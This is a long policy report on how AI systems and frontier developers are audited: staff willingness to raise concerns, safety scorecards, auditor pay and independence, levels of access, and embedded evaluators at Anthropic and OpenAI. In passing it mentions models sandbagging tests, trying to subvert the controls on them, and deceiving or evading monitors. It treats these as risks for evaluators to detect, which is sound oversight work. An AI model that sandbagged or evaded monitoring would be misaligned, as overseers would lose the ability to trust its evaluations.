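In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) investigated what gives people a "license to critique", the sense that they may raise an ethical objection. They recruited 16 people from three corporate teams and one group of activists. Each team played a card game for an hour and a half. The game pairs a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user, and players discuss what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually and asked how the game differed from ethical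 discussions in their ordinary work.

They found that what team members are willing to say depends partly on power within the team and partly on ideas about "scope", the range of concerns that colleagues accept as part of the job. Under a company policy on fairness, for example, the vendor's engineers might readily discuss whether the scores disadvantage women, but feel unable to ask whether software should reject people at all. Some practitioners told Madaio and colleagues they feared that raising a problem would harm their reputation. Even staff without that fear may discuss everything on the official list and still avoid the most important question.

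The game broadened discussions, but Widder and colleagues doubt that it would change products and think it is more useful for finding like-minded colleagues. The study covered only four teams, so it can identify pressures on staff but not measure how common they are. Many teams the researchers approached were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive, so the most guarded companies are probably missing.

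Evidence from frontier developers is more fragmentary. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports on a study for the US government in which workers at leading companies expressed significant concerns about safety. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed an anonymous survey asking staff at six frontier developers what stops them from speaking up. It has promised to report on the results but will not rank companies. Because respondents need not name their employer, AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Anonymity protects staff but makes the results hard to use for judging any one company.

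Public protest is another imperfect sign. Fortune (2026) links growing concern about AI risks to a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers. The number of signatures suggests that staff are willing to speak up, at least as a group, but it might also mean that raising concerns inside the companies had not worked.

### Public scorecards for frontier developers

Outsiders who cannot interview a developer's staff can grade what the developer discloses. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, does this in its AI Safety Index. The latest edition, from July 2026, uses evidence available up to 3 June 2026 to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

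The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results, and sent 35 questions to each of the nine companies, five of which replied. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall grade.

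The institute itself scored companies' whistleblowing policies, which cover insiders' reports of wrongdoing, on 29 points and gave the results to the experts. The table shows these scores beside the experts' grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 5.6 |
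| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |

These scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy but scored 5.6, largely because Google described its policy in the survey. Z.ai skipped that part of the survey and scored zero. Every company scored zero for measuring how well its reporting system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take. The institute gives no points where it has no information, so a company could do this privately and still score zero. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and that its methods may undervalue safety culture.

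The choice of document can also change the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25 per cent for its "speak-up culture", because the framework mentioned a policy on raising concerns but did not guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. The institute gave the revised policy, which OpenAI (2026) published in January, full marks for its rules against retaliation, but none on whether investigators and an anonymous employee can exchange messages. Neither score measures what happens to employees who use the policy.

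The index does try to look at behaviour. One indicator covers each company's record on dissent, including resignations over safety, leaks and claims of retaliation. The institute regards few leaks as a good sign because they suggest that companies solve problems internally, but few leaks could also mean that employees are afraid to speak. The institute found no reported incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the experts disagreed about how to interpret that.

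The institute is also not neutral. It gives companies credit on one of its 37 indicators for answering its survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still run a careful laboratory. Even so, the index is useful for comparing what companies have promised, and it has led several of them to explain practices they had not made public. It is much less useful for finding out whether an engineer at any of these companies could delay a launch.

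### Is culture too vague to audit?

An audit needs a stated criterion, and "a good safety culture" is too vague to be one, because two competent auditors could visit the same company and disagree. Such a culture also seems easy to fake, since a company can train its staff the week before a visit, choose cheerful people for the interviews and put up safety posters like NASA's.

An organisation can less easily stage its decisions when safety would cost it money or embarrass it, and these decisions often leave records. Until 2024, according to The Information, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored fairly well in the index, but Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.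 Companies' responses to competition are also on record. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

However, assessors have to interpret these records. The index lists a Google sales employee who claimed that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a tribunal dismissed all her claims, and her complaint had nothing to do with AI. A hired auditor may also see only what the contract allows, whereas the Columbia investigators could read NASA's internal emails. Staff who expect an auditor to read their messages may switch to phone calls, which leave no written record.

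Auditors can examine how an organisation handles safety concerns, which is a narrower task than judging its culture. They can ask for every safety concern that staff raised in the past year, choose ten at random, and follow each from the first message to the final decision, checking who replied, how long it took, and whether the launch date moved. Two auditors would probably agree on most of these facts even if they disagreed about the culture. They should also speak to people who have left, since a concern that a manager dismissed in conversation will not be in the records. California's SB 53 should make this kind of audit easier at frontier developers, because it requires an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

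### Who heard the first complaint about the shortlisting tool

Suppose a 56-year-old applicant emails the employer in the tool's first week to ask how anyone could have read her application in the four minutes before she was rejected. The recruiter forwards her email to the vendor, whose support desk replies that the system is working normally and closes the case.

An assessor who followed that email would learn a lot about the employer. The recruiter may have had no power to pause the tool and may not have known who could. He may have had a reason not to ask, if his manager judges him by how quickly he fills the posts. Without the tool, he would have to read all 900 applications, which would take 75 hours at five minutes each.

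At the vendor, the assessor could check whether other customers had forwarded similar complaints and whether the support desk had any way to pass them to the engineers. An old message might show that an engineer had suggested comparing scores by age and that a manager had put off the comparison until after the launch. That would explain how the fault reached the employer and give the assessor a reason to examine the vendor's other products.

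If no such message exists, the assessor learns less, because staff may have been afraid to raise the question or may not have thought of it. A vendor whose engineers speak freely can still build a tool that rejects older applicants, and only a test of the shortlists would reveal this. The employer may not be able to see the vendor's records at all unless it negotiated that right before buying the tool.

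## Who should assess: independence, pay and access

An assessor needs the vendor's permission to read its old messages, and people who get permission usually depend on the vendor for something. In-house assessors depend on the vendor most and outside investigators least. Other assessors give up some independence in return for some access.

| Assessor | What they need from the developer | What they can usually see |
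|---|---|---|
| In-house assessor | Salary, promotion and colleagues' goodwill | Code, data, plans and staff |
| Embedded evaluator (an outsider working inside the company) | Permission to enter and stay | Selected internal models, records and staff |
| Hired auditor | Fees and repeat business | Whatever the contract covers |
| Government tester | Cooperation, unless the law compels it | Models the developer submits |
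| Affected people | Often a job, a benefit or a service | The decisions they receive |
| Outside investigator | Nothing | Public products, public records and leaks |

In-house assessors can act earliest. Amazon's staff found discrimination in its hiring algorithm while the company could still drop it, and no outsider first had to learn that the algorithm existed. Hired auditors start later but work for many clients, so they may recognise a fault they have seen elsewhere. A contract can also give them access to records that no journalist would get.

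The case for embedded evaluators is that harm can arise before a product is public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

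Government testers do not need the developer's money, and they may know about threats that a private auditor does not. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the defence and security think tank RUSI. But governments change their priorities. In 2025 the United States refocused its testing centre on national security, including possible back doors in adversaries' AI systems, so the centre is unlikely to spend much time on harms to people such as rejected job applicants.

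Affected people know what a decision did to them, and they can object to a system's purpose as well as its error rate. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop Smart Check 20 months before the city did so. Outside investigators can choose questions that the developer would prefer to avoid. ProPublica needed no permission to examine COMPAS, and neither did the Cornell students who looked for missing bias audits.

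### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on pay comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new audit rules for two years.

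Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of honest measurement. Independent technical staff then repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

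Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, while the back-checks put the figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The effect held when the researchers compared the same audit firms under both systems, so the firms had already known how to measure pollution.

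Emissions from these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest average improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters. This is rare evidence that changing who pays the auditor can benefit the people an audit is meant to protect. However, the trial combined random assignment, central payment and back-checks, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

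Bias audits of hiring tools are the closest match in AI to Gujarat's plant audits. A city could collect the fees, assign the auditors and have a second auditor recalculate a sample of the impact ratios. With the original data, the second auditor could check an impact ratio as definitely as a smoke reading. But Gujarat's regulator knew which plants needed an audit and had a legal limit to enforce. New York lets employers decide whether its law covers them and sets no minimum ratio, so better-paid auditors would produce more honest reports, but only from the few employers that take part.

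The method transfers less well to frontier developers. There are only a handful of them, and few organisations are competent to examine their models, so random assignment might send a biosecurity specialist to investigate a software problem. No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, so two capable teams could spend weeks on the same model and disagree, and a back-check could not establish that either had lied. Central payment would still help, because it removes one reason for an evaluator to soften its conclusion.

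### Audits that online platforms buy for themselves

The EU's Digital Services Act uses the arrangement that failed in Gujarat but adds safeguards. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year, and they choose the auditor. An audit firm may not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and may not charge a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will make them, or to justify not making them.

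The platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Several auditors gave their clients a negative overall opinion, which can result from failing a single obligation. So paid auditors will sometimes report failures, at least when the law prescribes the questions and the report becomes public.

These reports still cannot show how many failures the auditors missed, because nobody repeated a random sample of their tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Some duties are also harder to check than others. An auditor can see whether a platform publishes a database of its advertisements, but has to judge whether it has properly assessed "systemic risks" to public debate. An auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to accept the platform's own view of what is enough, and so could give a negative opinion on a minor duty while being lenient on the most important one.

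### Dependence without a fee

Some evaluators take no fees. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it carried out there in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access, and may hope to be invited back the next year.

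Friendships can also affect an assessor's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under financial auditing standards, an accountant who had lived with or dated people at the audited firm would have a conflict of interest. SE Gyges also considers METR's team too small for the job.

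The risk is real, though the criticism does not show that these ties have changed a conclusion. METR has since disagreed publicly with Anthropic on an important point. It is also more open about its ties than most hired auditors, which lets readers take them into account. As further protection, Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

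### What assessors can learn from outputs, internals and people

Access to outputs alone, called black-box access, is enough to compare how a hiring tool scores matched applications. It is less reliable for showing that a model cannot do something. A chatbot that refuses to help with a cyberattack may lack the skill, or a safety filter may be hiding it, or the assessor may not have found the right prompt.

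Developers can reduce this problem without handing over the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version alongside the final one and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

White-box access covers the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An assessor can inspect the model's internal activity as it answers, or train it further to bring out abilities it did not show at first. This is useful for investigating sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. With access to the vendor's scoring formula, assessors of the shortlisting tool could look up how much it deducts for each year since an applicant left school. Grey-box access gives a partial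 view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word.

Neither kind of access lets an assessor see what the company knew or how it decided. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it said that a figure above two seemed plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

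METR had read both versions, along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models concerned was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a conclusion nobody could have reached by questioning Claude.

### Four levels of assurance

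Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Each higher level involves more access, more time and less reliance on the company's own statements.

| Level | Access | Duration | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Outputs of several versions of a system, including its reasoning; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
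| 2: moderate | Grey-box access; safety documents, samples of training logs, and interviews across departments | Months at least | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Several years | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
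| 4: very high | Everything, including hardware and unannounced inspections, for several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The first two levels differ mainly in whose evidence supports the conclusion. At Level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. If the company has a second, more dangerous model in-house, the auditor will probably not know. At Level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described, and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use.

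Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, perhaps those that have built a system within three months of the state of the art. When they wrote in January 2026, Level 3 was at least very difficult and Level 4 was impossible. They guessed that Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. Level 4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

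They also estimate that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million a year. These estimates are loose, but even the highest is small compared with what frontier developers spend on computing. From Level 3 up, someone other than the audited company has to pay.

The levels are a sensible way to stop a company from presenting three weeks of prompting as proof that its system is safe. They have not yet been shown to lead two auditors working at the same level to the same conclusion. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which gives them relevant experience and an interest in seeing demand for audits grow.

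### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and an evaluator who visits several companies could carry one firm's methods to another. Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses.

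Hurel and colleagues try to make this worry manageable by dividing it into seven specific risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the assessment ends. They rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure, and match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls. For each control, they say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible.

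The controls follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access their task requires, for only as long as they need it. An evaluator who only needs to send prompts would not receive the weights, and the account would close when the work ended. Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to agree on common names for levels of access, adopt shared standards for granting it, and revise both as attackers change their methods. Common terms would save each evaluator from negotiating a new contract with every company.

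The risk ratings are judgements, not counts of actual attacks. They came from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. Even so, the approach is better than refusing access just because it might be dangerous, since the developer has to name the danger and say whether a less restrictive control would deal with it.

Companies handle a similar conflict before a merger by letting a "clean team" read confidential files in a closed environment and keeping that team away from decisions in which the knowledge would be an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparable arrangements for AI, with monitored laptops or rooms on the developer's premises. They add that the developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its models to pass them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute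 have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Security is a good reason to make evaluators work on the company's computers, but a weaker reason to limit the questions they ask there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that bringing evaluators inside the company can give them deeper access under stronger security controls than sending material out to them.

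### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators "employee-like" access. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive it. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

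The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms for the six people from METR. They get company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

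OpenAI's programme followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask for redactions or a delay in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of the agreements.

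| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect bad behaviour |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
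| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit, because examining such models is one of the main reasons for embedding anyone.

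Conversations with staff are another weak point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rule that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but if an engineer told Apollo about an ignored warning and no record of it survived, OpenAI could keep the engineer's account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined, and how this limited its conclusions.

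Critics wanted assessors to have much more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

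The four assessors also differ in how independent their work is. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines at OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them make improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be valuable, but it resembles in-house assessment more than an audit.

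Delaying publication is easier to justify. If an assessor finds a way to steal a model, the company should fix the flaw before thieves can read about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI proposed in September included time to fix findings. Delay is harder to defend when the finding is that a company ignored its own safety policy, because thieves cannot exploit that and the public might learn of it only after the model's release.

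### What METR could publish

METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows how much depends on redaction. For eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

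Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top and lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This right was much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because METR began the work in August, before the announcement.

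Assessors who work inside a company do not always face redaction on this scale. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later study concerned how fast a company is improving its models, which is information competitors would value highly.

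Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, at this stage, a trusted auditor's verdict is a poor substitute for published evidence. A financial auditor applies settled rules, so readers can rely on the conclusion without seeing every invoice. There is no settled way yet to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and researchers cannot develop one if they have to trust one another's judgement without seeing the evidence. Anthropic would reply that the same evidence could help a rival build dangerous models sooner.

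Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different material. A description of how METR combined conflicting evidence would help other researchers without revealing a training method. Where even a description would reveal too much, a second body could read the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than giving them only to the managers responsible, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

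### Who can end the arrangement

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fails when the two sides disagree, because bank examiners are required by law and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, and SE Gyges argues that the company could revoke any authority METR has over it.

OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will expire without OpenAI having to revoke anything. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If Transluce objects to a restriction in the meantime, it can complain to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the board committee, but no one outside OpenAI can overrule them.

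An evaluator can also leave and publicly explain why, which would embarrass a company that has advertised its openness, as it did Axon when its ethics board resigned. But the evaluator would then lose access to the models it was monitoring. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least quarterly, and clear routes for escalating disagreements. Regular reports would help without the evaluator having to leave, because outsiders would notice if one were missing.

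Brundage and colleagues suggest another response when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records. This gives evaluators some power without any new law, provided they are willing to use it against a company whose invitation they need.

Better access to a few laboratories would still leave most AI systems unexamined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed schemes can ignore the most consequential ways in which AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Useful outside assessment should avoid all three failures. The embedded programmes do fairly well on the first, since they look for models that might work against their developers. They do little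 about the second, because studying a laboratory's training runs does not help someone whom software has wrongly refused a job or a benefit. Whether they avoid the third depends on what the evaluators may publish when their findings are unfavourable.

### Who should assess the shortlisting tool

The employer's own analyst could compare selection rates every month at little cost and would probably have noticed the gap for applicants over 50 in the first batch, but the analyst's manager might decide not to tell anyone. An auditor hired by the vendor could explain the gap, but would also want more work from the vendor. A journalist could submit matched applications without asking either company and publish the result, but might never learn which variable caused the gap.

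Employers could reduce these weaknesses by sharing the cost of audits. If 40 employers that use the same tool each paid $5,000 into a fund, it could pay for ten audits at $20,000 each. Eight would be of employers chosen at random, and the other two would be repeats of those audits by different auditors. No employer would choose its auditor, and no auditor would know in advance which audits would be repeated. A regulator should run the fund, since a trade association would depend on the same 40 employers.

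The auditors would still need the vendor's model and hiring records. Employers are in the best position to demand these before they sign the contract, while the vendor wants the sale. They could also insist that auditors be allowed to interview the engineers without the vendor's sales manager present. An employer that has already bought the tool can ask for the same things, but the vendor has much less reason to agree.

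## Standards for AI systems and for their auditors

Auditors paid from a shared fund could still reach conflicting verdicts on the shortlisting tool if each chose a different test, or if some didn't know how to test software. Standards are meant to prevent both problems by setting requirements for the tool and qualifications for its auditors. The EU has concentrated on requirements for systems, and lets many companies judge for themselves whether their systems comply. American states passed laws in 2026 that specify in detail who may audit an AI system but leave open most of the requirements for the system itself.

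### Four sources of criteria

An assessor can take a criterion from the law, a technical standard, a voluntary framework or the developer's own rules. Only the law binds a company that doesn't want to comply, but legislators usually write in general terms because one act has to cover many products. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. New York City's law is more exact and specifies how to calculate an impact ratio, but it leaves open the hardest part, which is deciding what ratio is too low.

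Committees of experts write detailed technical standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. A standard for an electric plug can give dimensions that anyone can measure, but standards for AI more often prescribe a procedure. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can therefore follow such a standard and still build a poor system.

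In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, released the AI Risk Management Framework, the best-known voluntary framework in the United States. It divides risk management into four functions. The vendor of the shortlisting tool would "govern" by deciding who is responsible for the tool's risks, "map" by describing how employers use it and whom it affects, "measure" by choosing and running tests, and "manage" by deciding what to do about the results.

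NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Two vendors could follow it equally closely while one accepts an impact ratio of 0.9 and the other accepts 0.5. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* correctly notes that state lawmakers have used NIST's work as a baseline. It also calls the framework the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk, which overlooks ISO/IEC 42001. NIST is now updating the framework.

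Frontier developers also write their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. The developer knows its models best and can revise its framework faster than any committee could. But it can also relax its requirements when a competitor gets ahead, and four large developers have already weakened or dropped commitments to pause development.

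| Source | Who writes it | Who has to follow it | Main weakness as a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators and regulators | Everyone it covers | Often too general to test against |
| Technical standard | Expert committees | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Often covers procedures and not results |
| NIST's framework | A government agency, after consultation | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk |
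| Developer's safety framework | The developer | The developer, if a law or its own promise holds it to the text | The developer can change it |

In practice the four depend on each other. A law may refer to a standard for the details, or require a developer to write a framework and then follow it. An auditor who reports that a company "complies" should therefore name the document that contains the test and say who wrote it.

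### The EU's conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI, including recruitment, as high-risk. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. This assessment covers the product itself and is separate from the rights assessment that some organisations must do before using a system.

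For most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it designed the system and will monitor it as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database. If it later makes a substantial change to the system, it must repeat the assessment.

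The vendor of the shortlisting tool could therefore put a CE mark on it without anyone outside the company having tested it. The vendor must still keep the documentation for ten years and hand it over if a national authority demands it, and can be fined for a false declaration. But an authority is unlikely to check unless someone gives it a reason to, and a rejected applicant seldom has enough information to do so.

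Two groups of products face more outside scrutiny. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to examine such products. AI that is part of a product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

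Harmonised standards are European standards written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Evidence can overturn the presumption, and a provider may prove compliance another way. Few companies will want to, because following a published standard is cheaper than defending their own method. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption.

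The committees writing these standards fell behind schedule, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules. The requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then the vendor can sell its tool in Europe without a conformity assessment, although discrimination and data protection law already apply.

### Whether standards committees should settle questions of value

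To turn the Act's requirement to look for discriminatory bias in training data into instructions for vendors, a committee must decide which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable. Amsterdam faced the same choices with Smart Check. Engineers can calculate any of the measures, but technical expertise is not enough to decide which kind of mistake is worse.

The case against leaving this to standards bodies is that they are private organisations with unelected members. Taking part requires years of meetings, which is easier for a large technology company than for a disability charity. The presumption of conformity gives the resulting standards much of the force of law, yet people may have to pay to read them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, but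 campaigners had to go to court for access, which they would not have to do for ordinary legislation.

Supporters of the system can point out that Europe has regulated machinery, toys and medical devices this way for decades. Legislators set the aims and experts work out the tests, which they can revise without reopening the law. Members of parliament are poorly placed to specify how many test applications a vendor should run. Without a standard, each vendor would settle the questions of value alone, with less scrutiny than a committee would provide. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the committees fail to produce adequate standards.

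A committee can try to avoid the problem by requiring vendors to choose a measure of fairness and document their reasons, but that leaves the choice to the company with the most to gain from a lenient measure. It would be better for a legislature or regulator, which answers to the public, to decide which groups to compare and what gap requires action. The committee would then decide how large a sample to use and how to handle missing data. These two kinds of decisions will sometimes overlap. Excluding very small groups is statistically sound, for instance, but it is also why Indigenous applicants are largely missing from New York's bias audits.

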